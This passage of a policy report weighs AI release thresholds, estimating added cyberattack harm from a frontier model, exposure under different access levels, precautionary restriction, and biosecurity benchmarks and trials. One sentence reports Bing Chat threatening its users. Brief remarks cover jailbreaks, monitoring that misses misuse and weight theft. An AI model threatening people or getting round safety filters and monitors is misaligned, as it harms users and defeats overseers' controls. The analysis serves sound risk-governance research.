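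Each scenario covers only part of the danger, so the overall limit has to be divided among scenarios. If one ransomware scenario represents a tenth of all cyber harm, for example, its share of a $1 billion limit might be $100 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet produce a total for all risks, because credible scenarios have to be narrow. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns against settling too early on a simplified score, because a single risk may involve many interacting scenarios.

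Simplifying assumptions can also shift the result. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose AI is equally likely to be a weak tool, with 1,000 attempts a year and a 10% success rate, or a strong one, with 3,000 attempts and a 30% success rate. The expected number of successes is the average of 100 and 900, or 500. An analyst who averaged the attempts and the success rates separately would get 2,000 × 20%, or 400. The error grows if harm per success also rises with the strength of the tool.

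Jackson and colleagues compare the scenario method with one that maps the causes of harm across the whole system, including defences, and directly estimates the probability of crossing a limit. They find no consensus on which method suits which risk.

### A worked example for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published in July 2026, takes the calculation all the way to access levels. It compares expected annual harm with and without AI for each type of attack, or pathway, and scales the total to each access level:

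> Added harm = sum over pathways of (attempts × success probability × harm per success, with AI) − (the same product without AI)
>
> Harm at an access level = exposure scalar × added harm under public hosted access

When an attack requires several steps, its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of completing each one. In the paper's estimates for taking over a company's network, 60% of attackers get in, 50% of those run their own code, 70% of those gain higher privileges, and 65% of those spread to other machines. The remaining steps are collecting data, getting it out and profiting from it, with success rates of 90%, 85% and 80%. Multiplying all seven percentages gives an overall probability of about 8.4%, even though each step succeeds at least half the time. Each percentage covers only attackers who completed the previous steps, so the multiplication is valid even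 when the same skill helps at several steps.

Because the probabilities of success at each step multiply, help from AI matters most at the steps where attackers are most likely to fail. Perfect help with running code would double the number of successful attackers, because half of those who reach that step fail there. Perfect help with collecting data would raise the number by only a ninth. When attackers can take alternative routes to the same goal, they fail only if every route they try fails. If phishing works 40% of the time and exploiting a software flaw independently works 30% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.7, or 58%.

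For its main calculation, the paper starts from an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year and divides this total among ten pathways. It then estimates how many more attacks would occur if the public could use Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026.

| Type of attack | Attempts a year without AI | Extra attempts with AI | Share of extra attempts that succeed | Harm per success | Added harm a year |
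|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 80 million | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Common malware | 20 million | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 2 million | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware or network takeover at large firms | 50,000 | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
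| Data theft and extortion at large firms | 25,000 | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Unknown flaws used against well-defended targets | 2,500 | 125 | 1% | $50 million | $0.06 billion |
| Attacks through software suppliers | 700 | 35 | 1% | $500 million | $0.18 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 1.2 | 0.2% | $3 billion | $0.01 billion |
| National-scale compromise | 12 | 0.24 | 0.1% | $10 billion | $0.002 billion |
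| **Total** | | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

The 60% success rate comes from a simulated company network, where Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts. But nearly three quarters of the added harm comes from the first four rows, where most attacks need little skill and cause modest losses.

### From added harm to access levels

The exposure scalar converts the total for public hosted access into a total for any other access level. The paper's detailed tables use a different scalar for each tier of attacker, because identity checks stop an amateur more easily than a foreign intelligence service with a front company.

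| Access level | Exposure scalar | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public hosted access | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Public hosted access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

A regulator can also start from a harm limit and calculate the largest tolerable exposure, which is the limit divided by the added harm under public hosted access. If the limit is $1 billion a year and the added harm is $67.9 billion a year, the largest tolerable exposure is about 1.5%. A limit of $500 million lowers it to about 0.7%.

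On these figures, the developer could not offer the model to the public even with safety filters, but could offer it to vetted users. This result depends heavily on the limit set for expected harm. If a government tolerated $200 billion a year, in line with the framework that defined severe harm as hundreds of billions of dollars, the largest tolerable exposure would be almost 3, and the developer could even release the weights openly, which has a scalar of 2.

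### What a regulator would have to audit

A company might say that only vetted users can reach its model, but the label alone would not tell a regulator whether exposure is below 1.5%. The paper breaks the scalar into parts that an auditor could try to measure:

> Exposure = actor access × capability retained × throughput × detection failure + leakage

Actor access is the share of would-be attackers who get an account. Capability retained is how much of the dangerous ability they can still use, for example after a jailbreak. Throughput reflects how fast they can work, and detection failure is the share of misuse that monitoring misses. Leakage covers ways to bypass the controls altogether, such as stealing the weights.

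Suppose a tenth of attackers get accounts, filters leave them half the model's dangerous ability, usage limits halve their speed, and monitoring misses 40% of misuse. The product is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 1%. Adding 0.4% for leakage brings exposure to 1.4%, which just meets the company's target. Fairly weak controls can therefore meet the target together if each works independently of the others. But because leakage is added to the product, leakage of 2% would make the company miss the target however well it checked identities.

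An auditor would need to know how often false applicants pass the identity checks, how often jailbreaks work, how much misuse escapes monitoring, how often criminals take over legitimate accounts and how secure the weights are. Companies hold much of this information, and some of it may not be public. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* concludes that no current legal instrument empowers an oversight body to compel such audits and enforce a common threshold across companies.

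### How much the dollar figures can support

The paper acknowledges that its inputs are weak. The ten pathways are the paper's own assumptions, adjusted to add up to $500 billion, and the exposure scalars are unsourced guesses. The $500 billion figure has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every dollar result scales with it. Across that range, the largest tolerable exposure under a $1 billion limit falls from about 7.4% to 0.7%.

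The limit of an extra $1 billion is also too small to detect. It is 0.2% of the $500 billion yearly total for cybercrime harm, which researchers know only to within hundreds of billions. Even the predicted $67.9 billion could fall within that uncertainty, so yearly totals could hardly contradict the estimate. Counts of particular attacks, such as ransomware against large firms, would test the estimate better.

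Some of the errors probably make the total too low. The formula compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it, but the table counts only the extra attempts and assumes existing attackers succeed no more often than before. If existing attackers also reached the higher success rates in the first six rows, they would add $96.5 billion, for a total of about $164 billion. Attack volume could also rise far more than the paper assumes if AI systems carried out attacks without waiting for people.

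Other errors make the total too high. The calculation leaves out any benefit defenders get from AI, though the authors believe that defensive AI is most mature against phishing, email fraud and common malware. If defensive AI cancelled half the added harm in the first four rows, the total would fall to $43.1 billion, and if it cancelled all of that harm, the total would fall to $18.25 billion. The 60% success rate against large firms is also about seven times the 8.4% found by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step of a network takeover. The authors leave this mismatch as an open question.

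They are most confident that the added harm from public hosted access exceeds the $1 billion limit, because even at the bottom of the cybercrime range it is $13.6 billion. That conclusion holds under any one of these corrections but fails if several apply together. With the lowest cybercrime estimate, complete protection against the first four types of attack, and the 8.4% success rate for large firms, the total drops to about $0.55 billion. The case for vetted access is more easily overturned, since its added harm of $0.32 billion would exceed the limit if the scalars were a little over three times too low.

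A more basic problem is that the $1 billion limit barely distinguishes one model from another. The paper calculates that a model unable to complete the simulated network attack even once would still add $49.9 billion a year in expected harm under public hosted access. To meet the limit, its exposure would have to fall to 2%, compared with 1.5% for Mythos Preview. A regulator who applied the limit strictly would therefore have to withdraw much weaker models from public access. Either the limit is far too strict for everyday cybercrime, or the paper greatly overestimates how much ordinary models add to phishing and fraud.

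The $1 billion figure also comes from a different kind of rule. California's SB 53 uses it for the damage from a single incident, whereas the paper compares it with a year's total across millions of incidents. It acknowledges this and treats the figure only as a reference for scale. In the table, only disruption of critical infrastructure and national-scale compromise cause more than $1 billion per success on average. The extra attempts at these two would succeed about 0.0026 times a year, or roughly once in 380 years. Some attacks in the other rows could exceed their average and pass $1 billion too, so the true rate of billion-dollar incidents would be higher. Still, the assumptions that put the annual total 68 times over the limit also make an additional billion-dollar incident look rare. A government has to decide whether it wants to prevent large annual losses or single billion-dollar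 incidents, because a restriction aimed at mass fraud would differ from one aimed at attacks on power grids.

The lowest proposed trigger does not depend on the dollar figures. It would require enhanced safeguards once a model can complete the simulated network attack at all within a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026, and under the proposal the change from never to sometimes counts as important whatever the harm estimates turn out to be. The same trigger would also apply to every company. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and crossed the company's own cyber threshold, which led to new safeguards. Mythos Preview did better but triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold.

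This reply defends the trigger by separating it from expected harm. Koessler and colleagues would have a regulator choose a tolerable level of harm and derive the capability threshold from it, whereas the trigger is based on a visible jump in test results. A threshold derived from the $1 billion limit would also have applied to earlier models. The trigger may still be a sensible rule, but its support comes from evidence about what models can do. The harm calculation mainly helps to show which access levels deserve scrutiny.

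### Where the method gives no number

Expected harm can guide a restriction only if analysts can trace how a capability leads to damage. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* does not attempt this for AI systems that automate AI research, because the effects have no precedent and could worsen many other risks at once. Instead, it proposes a limit based on the speed of AI progress, which a model would cross by making progress at least five times faster than the past trend for at least three months. On Anthropic's index of test scores, progress up to Mythos Preview was about 2.7 times the earlier trend.

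The paper can describe the pathway to a biological attack but cannot put numbers on it. An attacker has to plan, obtain materials, produce and prepare an agent, and release it. If planning succeeded half the time and each of the four practical stages succeeded 10% of the time, one attempt in 20,000 would succeed. Perfect help with planning would double that rate, while doubling the success rate of every practical stage would multiply it by 16. A model that answers every planning question correctly may therefore add less risk than one that gives moderate help with practical work. The paper also cautions that attackers may have several ways to complete some stages, so assigning each stage a single probability can make an attack look harder than it is.

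To set a threshold from this structure, analysts would need the real probabilities, the number of attempts and the harm per success. Cyber analysts can check such figures against breach reports and police statistics. Sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted, nobody has observed a success rate for the full chain, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each stage, but there is no record of past attacks to check their estimates against. The paper also identifies no biological test that covers the whole chain, is widely accepted among researchers and remains too hard for the best models. The closest candidates are Anthropic's trials with expert participants, which other researchers cannot repeat.

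They therefore set no number for biology but specify what a future threshold should look like. It would apply when a model, in a simulation based on expert estimates, multiplies the chance of completing the chain by more than a figure fixed in advance, possibly two. The improvement would have to come from the practical stages where attackers now tend to fail, and there are no expert estimates for those stages yet.

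Even with them, a ratio would not limit expected harm. Doubling a one-in-ten-million chance adds far less risk than doubling a one-in-a-hundred chance, which is why Koessler and colleagues advise stating increases in absolute terms. They also recommend a wider margin of safety for harms that are severe and irreversible. A regulator cannot calculate that margin for biology without a starting estimate of the risk, so while researchers look for an estimate, it has to decide on other grounds whether to restrict a model.

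## The case for restricting before the evidence is complete

A regulator has to decide whether to restrict a model even when it cannot estimate the risk. Supporters of early restriction want it to withhold anything that nobody could withdraw later. They can hold this view without believing that a particular model is dangerous, because they think the enormous and permanent harm a dangerous model could cause would be worse than temporarily losing the benefits of a harmless one.

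The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of advanced AI, made this case in March 2024 in its comments for NTIA's report on open weights. MIRI (2024) held that developers should release weights only if they can be confident that this will not cause significant harm. Developers would then have to show that a model is safe, whereas under the demonstrated-risk position critics have to show that it is dangerous. MIRI thought that the models of the time probably could not cause a catastrophe, and it saw good reasons to make them more open so that outside researchers could study them, but it wanted to set the precedent before stronger models arrived.

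### Evidence that arrives with the harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the best models improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. This makes the evidence dilemma worse, because a government that waits for conclusive evidence before starting work may finish its law several generations of models too late.

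A good safety record can also mislead. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before the 1986 disaster. Those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. But nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a one-in-ten chance of disaster on every flight would still complete nine flights in a row about 39% of the time. Similarly, a model that would cause a catastrophe about once in 20 years has about a 95% chance of getting through its first year on the market without one.

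Open weights add another difficulty because a model can become more capable after release. MIRI points out that people keep finding better ways to prompt a model, connect it to other software and train it further. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which a team of AI agents did 4.3 times as well as a single agent on a test of cyber vulnerabilities. A test on release day may therefore understate what attackers can do with the model a year later, and nobody can recall the copies.

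### Evidence that companies have reasons not to produce

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what safety problems they found and how the model performed on internal tests. Outsiders often see only what the company chooses to publish. In February 2023, Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a web assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Casper and colleagues report that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published an explanation of their causes that could have helped other researchers.

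Companies may also have a legal reason to avoid looking for risks in their products. Casper and colleagues quote guidance for businesses that describes how an engineer's email about a possible design flaw could later implicate the company in a lawsuit. If regulators can restrict a system only after someone has demonstrated added risk, a developer that never tests for that risk is safer from regulation than one that tests for it and publishes the result. The market does little to correct this incentive, since much of the harm would fall on people other than the developer and its customers.

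Casper and colleagues add that industries facing regulation have called for more evidence as a delaying tactic, in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. This history is a reason to check who is asking for more evidence and what evidence they would accept. It doesn't show that every such request is insincere, and Casper and colleagues describe those who call for evidence-based AI policy as a varied group.

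Casper and colleagues also propose something milder than a general policy of early restriction. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a requirement to print a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. They argue the opposite for process rules, because these produce the missing evidence and usually require little more than paperwork from developers. Their 15 proposals include registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

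The argument about hidden evidence justifies making companies test their models and disclose the results now. A ban on releasing weights is a substantive rule, so supporters also need the argument about irreversible harm to justify holding a model back while that evidence is gathered.

Newman and colleagues go further and call for intolerable-risk thresholds, which are measurable points at which specific dangerous scenarios become possible. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set these thresholds, with safety margins to allow for uncertainty. A developer's plan for a model that approaches a threshold would have to include the option of not releasing it. Their example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed the company's early warning level for help with cyberattacks in 2025. Google announced this and sped up its work on safeguards, but unlike drug and food companies,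 it was free to decide alone where the threshold lay, whether the model had crossed it and what to do.

### What a delay is worth

A hypothetical example shows when waiting is better. Suppose a developer could publish a model's weights now, and that only the next two years matter. The model brings 10 units of benefit a year. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it at any point causes 200 units of irreversible harm.

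| Choice | Expected benefit | Expected harm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Wait a year for a perfect test | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait a year for a test that catches 40% of dangerous models | 9.6 | 12 | −2.4 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then release | 10 | 20 | −10 |

If releasing a model now would bring 20 units of benefit over two years but carry a 10% chance of losing 200, the expected net benefit is zero. Running a perfect test first would delay release by a year and forgo that year's benefit. The model would then have a 90% chance of passing and bringing 10 units in the second year, for an expected benefit of 9.

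The weaker test clears every safe model and also 60% of the dangerous ones. The developer therefore releases the model 96% of the time, for an expected benefit of 9.6 units. But in 6% of cases it releases a dangerous model, for an expected harm of 12 units. Waiting is worse than releasing immediately, because it gives up a year of benefit and removes only 40% of the danger. In this example, waiting for a test is better than releasing immediately only if the test catches more than about 53% of dangerous models.

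A careful regulator would not release the model after the weaker test. A model that passes still has a 6.25% chance of being dangerous, so releasing it would bring an expected harm of 12.5 units against 10 units of benefit. Keeping the weights private is better because never releasing has a value of zero. A delay that was supposed to last a year can therefore become a permanent ban without anyone having found a danger.

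The case for waiting also depends on the 10% figure. If the chance of danger were only 1%, releasing now would be worth 18 units and waiting for the perfect test 9.9. Even a perfect test is worth the wait only if the chance of danger exceeds about 5%. Supporters of early restriction therefore need an estimate of this chance to show that the delay is worthwhile, though they often say that nobody can estimate such chances well.

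Irreversibility matters just as much. Suppose the developer instead offers the model as a hosted service and, if it proves dangerous, can withdraw it after a year, when it has done 20 units of harm instead of 200. Releasing now is then worth 17 units (10 in the first year, plus an expected 9 in the second, minus 2 for expected harm), which is more than waiting for the perfect test is worth. The same doubts about a model can therefore justify keeping its weights private while allowing a hosted service, if the developer would notice the harm and could stop most of it.

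### Objections to early restriction

Critics say precaution has no natural stopping point, because anyone can imagine a danger the tests have missed. MIRI's standard illustrates the problem. MIRI would treat a model as safe from misuse if a skilled evaluator, using every feasible enhancement, could not get meaningful help with dangerous tasks. But MIRI adds that undiscovered techniques might make the model more capable, and that nobody can currently establish the limits of what a model can do. A developer who took both statements literally could never release the weights of an advanced model.

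The objection is weaker against a rule with a clear end condition, such as withholding the weights of models with a specific ability until researchers finish a specific study. But such a rule doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of, which MIRI considers a serious gap.

Restrictions can also cause irreversible harm. A hospital may leave a software flaw unrepaired because its staff could not use the model that would have found it, and patients may die before a delayed model helps to develop their treatment. A principle that forbids irreversible harm therefore cannot by itself settle whether to restrict a model. Supporters of restriction have to argue that release could cause much more harm than restriction would. That argument is plausible for an engineered pandemic but hard to maintain for ordinary fraud.

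Excessive caution can even weaken safety work. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the first company safety policies and later joined Anthropic, writes that if a safeguard is burdensome and achieves little, staff may satisfy its wording but ignore its purpose, and people who resent it may turn against safety measures in general. He worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing the theft of model weights led it to neglect many small improvements that would have made the whole company more secure.

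Another objection is that precaution protects companies that are already large. If a required trial costs $5 million, it adds 1% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, but doubles the cost of one that took $5 million. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) warns against burdensome requirements that unfairly help incumbents. A rule that applies only to the most capable models would avoid much of this problem, since few small companies train them. It would still affect people who build on other developers' open weights.

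Closed weights also make outsiders more dependent on the developer for evidence, which worries Casper and colleagues. MIRI recommends investing in ways for outside researchers to study future models without holding the weights. A government that keeps weights private without providing such access would make its next decision harder.

### Fixing the trigger in advance

One compromise is the if-then commitment, which many company safety policies already use. The developer agrees in advance to put specific safeguards in place if a model shows a dangerous ability. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Karnofsky argues for a version in which the developer also delays the model if those safeguards are not ready. People who expect a dangerous ability within a year and people who think it will never appear can both sign, because the second group expects to do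 little more than test.

Karnofsky's main example of a capability that should trigger restrictions is a model's ability to guide someone through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and suggests that a chance of success above 10% might count as too high. If a model had this capability, its developer could offer it only in settings where a determined attacker would reliably fail to get this help, and would have to store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that could do neither should not keep the model.

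Nobody can test that trigger directly, because the experiment would require volunteers to make and release real weapons. Researchers instead use easier tasks, such as laboratory work with harmless substitutes or questions about biology. A model that fails these tasks would probably fail the real one, but a pass is inconclusive. Karnofsky therefore recommends a buffer, so that safeguards take effect when a model comes near the trigger. Such a commitment could also forbid releasing the weights of any model that reaches the trigger, but he notes that the benefits of open weights are especially large. A risk might therefore justify tighter control of a hosted model without justifying a ban on open weights.

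Karnofsky thought from the start that voluntary commitments would not hold once large profits were at stake, and that the method works better against a few large disasters than against harm that builds up through many small incidents. He also expected that nobody could ever completely rule out that a model had reached a trigger.

Anthropic has since run into that last problem. When it announced version 3.0 of its safety policy in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its preset capability levels had turned out far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, which amounted to another weak test in the terms of the example above, because its results were still ambiguous, partly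 because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

Despite the doubt, Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. One benefit was better classifiers for blocking dangerous biology and chemistry requests. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved the same resistance to jailbreaks without something like the policy. The safeguards were bearable because Anthropic could still sell the model. The next levels would have required protection against attacks by governments, which Karnofsky thought the company could achieve in time only by stopping or greatly slowing its work.

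Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's policy, writes that everyone knew how damaging it would be to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions. A trigger fixed in advance was supposed to stop a company from explaining away a bad result, but a consequence as severe as an automatic pause gives the company a reason not to find that result. Anthropic responded by removing the automatic pause.

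A government could instead keep the consequence and have someone else judge whether a model has reached the trigger, as Newman and colleagues propose. Applying the same rule to every developer would also weaken the argument that a cautious company only loses ground to careless ones. Both sides in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* gave reasons to prefer law to promises. One critic wrote that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment at any time. A defender of the original policies replied that the policies had always depended heavily on governments turning them into regulation.

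Any such law would have to specify what happens when test results are unclear, since Anthropic's case suggests that they can stay unclear for a long time. A workable rule might require safeguards that leave the model in use, such as classifiers on a hosted service, as soon as developers can no longer show that the risk is low. It could reserve a ban on hosted access for stronger evidence of danger. It would ban the release of open weights on weaker evidence, because nobody can undo a release.

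### Restrictions with a review date

A government that has no agreed trigger can restrict a model for a fixed period and then decide again. This answers the complaint that precautionary restrictions never end, but only if new evidence is available by the review. Suppose officials restrict a model for twelve months and commission a study that takes eighteen. At the review, they will know no more than before and will have lost a year of benefit, like the developer in the last row of the table. Officials should choose the study first and schedule the review for when it will be finished.

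The results of a year-long trial will describe an old model if developers release a stronger one every few months. A restriction that names one product will also go out of date. Officials can reduce these problems by writing the rule to cover an ability, such as practical help with virology, and by running the same tasks on each new model while the trial continues. Bommasani and colleagues recommend something similar for legal thresholds in general, and advise governments to be ready to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

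A restriction also needs a default for when nobody acts by the review date. The virology rule sketched earlier would lapse, which is reasonable for a hosted service because the government can restore the limit if the service causes trouble. If the rule covers open weights, a single missed deadline could permit a release that nobody can reverse. It would be safer to keep such a restriction in place until officials decide to lift it, and to require them to publish reasons for each extension so that the ban does not become permanent through neglect.

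### Evidence without observed harm

The disagreement narrows if evidence includes more than harm that has already happened. In the California report, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested in September 2024, Bommasani and colleagues argue that sound policy can also draw on modelling, simulations, adversarial testing (in which experts try to make a system fail) and comparisons with earlier technologies. They point out that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

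That prediction rests on well-understood physics. Nobody has an equally good theory of how an AI model's answers lead to a completed attack, so a simulation of such an attack deserves less confidence. Bommasani and colleagues' example from the energy industry is a closer comparison to AI. In 1968, a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possible melting of the ice caps. ExxonMobil's own researchers later projected global warming with 63–83% accuracy, while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain. The models were good enough to act on decades before the worst damage, and outside review could have helped governments act on them.

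The early internet shows that waiting can do harm even when nobody hides anything. Researchers had been warning about weak security for years when a graduate student released a self-copying program in 1988. He only wanted to count the connected machines, but within a day the program had compromised 5–10% of them. Officials mostly dealt with incidents one at a time, and by the time the network was commercial, its insecure foundations were hard to replace.

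Such comparisons can mislead if analysts pick only the cases in which the warnings came true. US controls on encryption also followed a serious warning, but the government later abandoned them. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI companies may not have the same motives as tobacco or oil companies. They also include cases in which regulation supported both safety and innovation, such as seat belts and building codes. A comparison is most useful when it identifies a mechanism that someone can check, such as whether a company holds risk estimates that contradict its public statements.

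The California report advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk rather than restrict whatever might be dangerous. Its lead writer, Rishi Bommasani, also helped write the six-step framework for measuring marginal risk. But the report would accept a model or simulation as evidence of that risk before anyone has been harmed. A supporter of the demonstrated-risk position could accept this and still reject MIRI's standard. The two sides would then disagree about how reliable a particular test or model has to be, which researchers can investigate.

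## Whether tests of a model predict real harm

A restriction based on a test assumes that a model's score is related to the harm people could do with the model. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, argues that safety tests are experiments, and that readers should ask what each one measured and which claims the result supports. A correct answer about virology helps with only some of the steps needed to cause an outbreak. A test that covers more of those steps can support stronger claims about harm.

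| Evidence | What researchers measure | What it can justify | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge benchmarks | Whether a model answers expert questions correctly | Closer testing, or less concern if the model does badly | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Realistic task tests | Whether a model completes a piece of work, such as breaking into a simulated network | Safeguards on the ability in question | How real targets and real users would change the result |
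| Randomised trials with people | How much better people do with the model than a similar group without it | An estimate of uplift for those people on those tasks | Other users, newer models and any steps the trial skipped |
| Incidents | What attackers did and what damage followed | Action against a harm that is already happening | How much AI added, and disasters that have not happened yet |

The table orders the evidence by how close it is to real harm, not by quality. A careful benchmark can be more informative than a trial with ten volunteers. How close a test comes to real harm also varies by field. A model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself by running commands on a network, so a realistic task test comes fairly close to a real attack. In biology, somebody usually has to do the work by hand, and most task tests leave that part out.

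### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known biology benchmark is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio helped develop. Each question describes a laboratory experiment and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own experience. Other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it, and the developers dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. The developers also left out a small amount of material they judged too hazardous.

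Virologists who took the test as a human baseline answered only questions in the areas where each claimed expertise, and they averaged 22.1%. OpenAI's o3, the leading model when the test came out in 2025, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions each had answered. Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, had already beaten the median virologist. Scores have risen since. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions in November 2026, compared with 21.1% for experts, and tied for third among 13 models. The 52% is not directly comparable with o3's 43.8%, because o3 also had to answer the questions with images.

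An expert score of 22% looks strangely low. The official answer to each question is a consensus among a few virologists, and SecureBio found that individual experts often failed to identify it. Models were surprisingly good at identifying it, perhaps because their training data contains the views of many specialists. On some questions, models consistently disagreed with the official answer, so that answer may be wrong. A model that beats 94% of virologists therefore gives the agreed answer more often than they do, but it would not necessarily run a better laboratory.

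SecureBio also points out that the test does not measure how hazardous a model is, because it covers only standard techniques that researchers use daily. As with the easier tasks that Karnofsky recommends, a low score is more informative than a high one. METR (2026) notes that companies could use poor benchmark results to help rule out risks until models began to outperform experts. The reasonable response to a high score is to run a test that more closely resembles laboratory work.

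SecureBio suggests that public models should not give expert guidance on the methods most useful for causing mass harm, but that legitimate researchers should keep access to it. This narrow restriction rests mainly on a judgement about how dangerous those methods are. The benchmark adds support by showing that models can now give good advice on similar methods.

### Tests of realistic laboratory work

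Some newer tests replace exam questions with pieces of real work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks. The benchmark uses raw experimental data because the tidy charts in papers can hide the failed experiments and ambiguous images that laboratory workers deal with. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of another test, in which a research firm used harmless organisms to measure how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out on its own.

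A few tests have used physical equipment. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review published in September, describes a benchmark called ABC-Bench. Every AI agent tested on it did better than the median human expert at designing DNA fragments and automating laboratory work. In three follow-up experiments, a robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high.

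These results are a reason to put safeguards on the specific abilities involved. They are weaker evidence about beginners, who may not own a robot, know which task to set or notice when the output is wrong. Researchers can only learn how well beginners do by giving them a model and watching them work.

### The Active Site trial

In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomized trial with 153 people in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to test whether language models help novices with biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the web,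 and 76 to use only the web. The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered at the time, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first took a four-hour course in using language models.

Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that represented stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the materials were harmless or low-risk. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers chose in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three core tasks.

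| Task | With language models | Web only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 81.8% | 77.6% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 15.6% | 18.4% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18.2% | 11.8% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |
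| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **−1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9)** |

Four people with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five people without them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that experts and experienced forecasters had expected the models to help much more, with a median forecast that 27% of the group with models would complete the tasks.

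The models may still have helped. For the core tasks, the interval (the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well) runs from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven. A gain of five points, which would raise the success rate from about 7% to 12%, is well inside that range. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

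Other measurements point to a modest benefit. Participants with models successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 79.7% of those with models completed that task, compared with 62.5% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also split four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps and found that more people with models than without completed 21 of them. In an analysis designed after the trial, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that models would make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with a small loss, no effect or a doubling, but probably not a fivefold increase.

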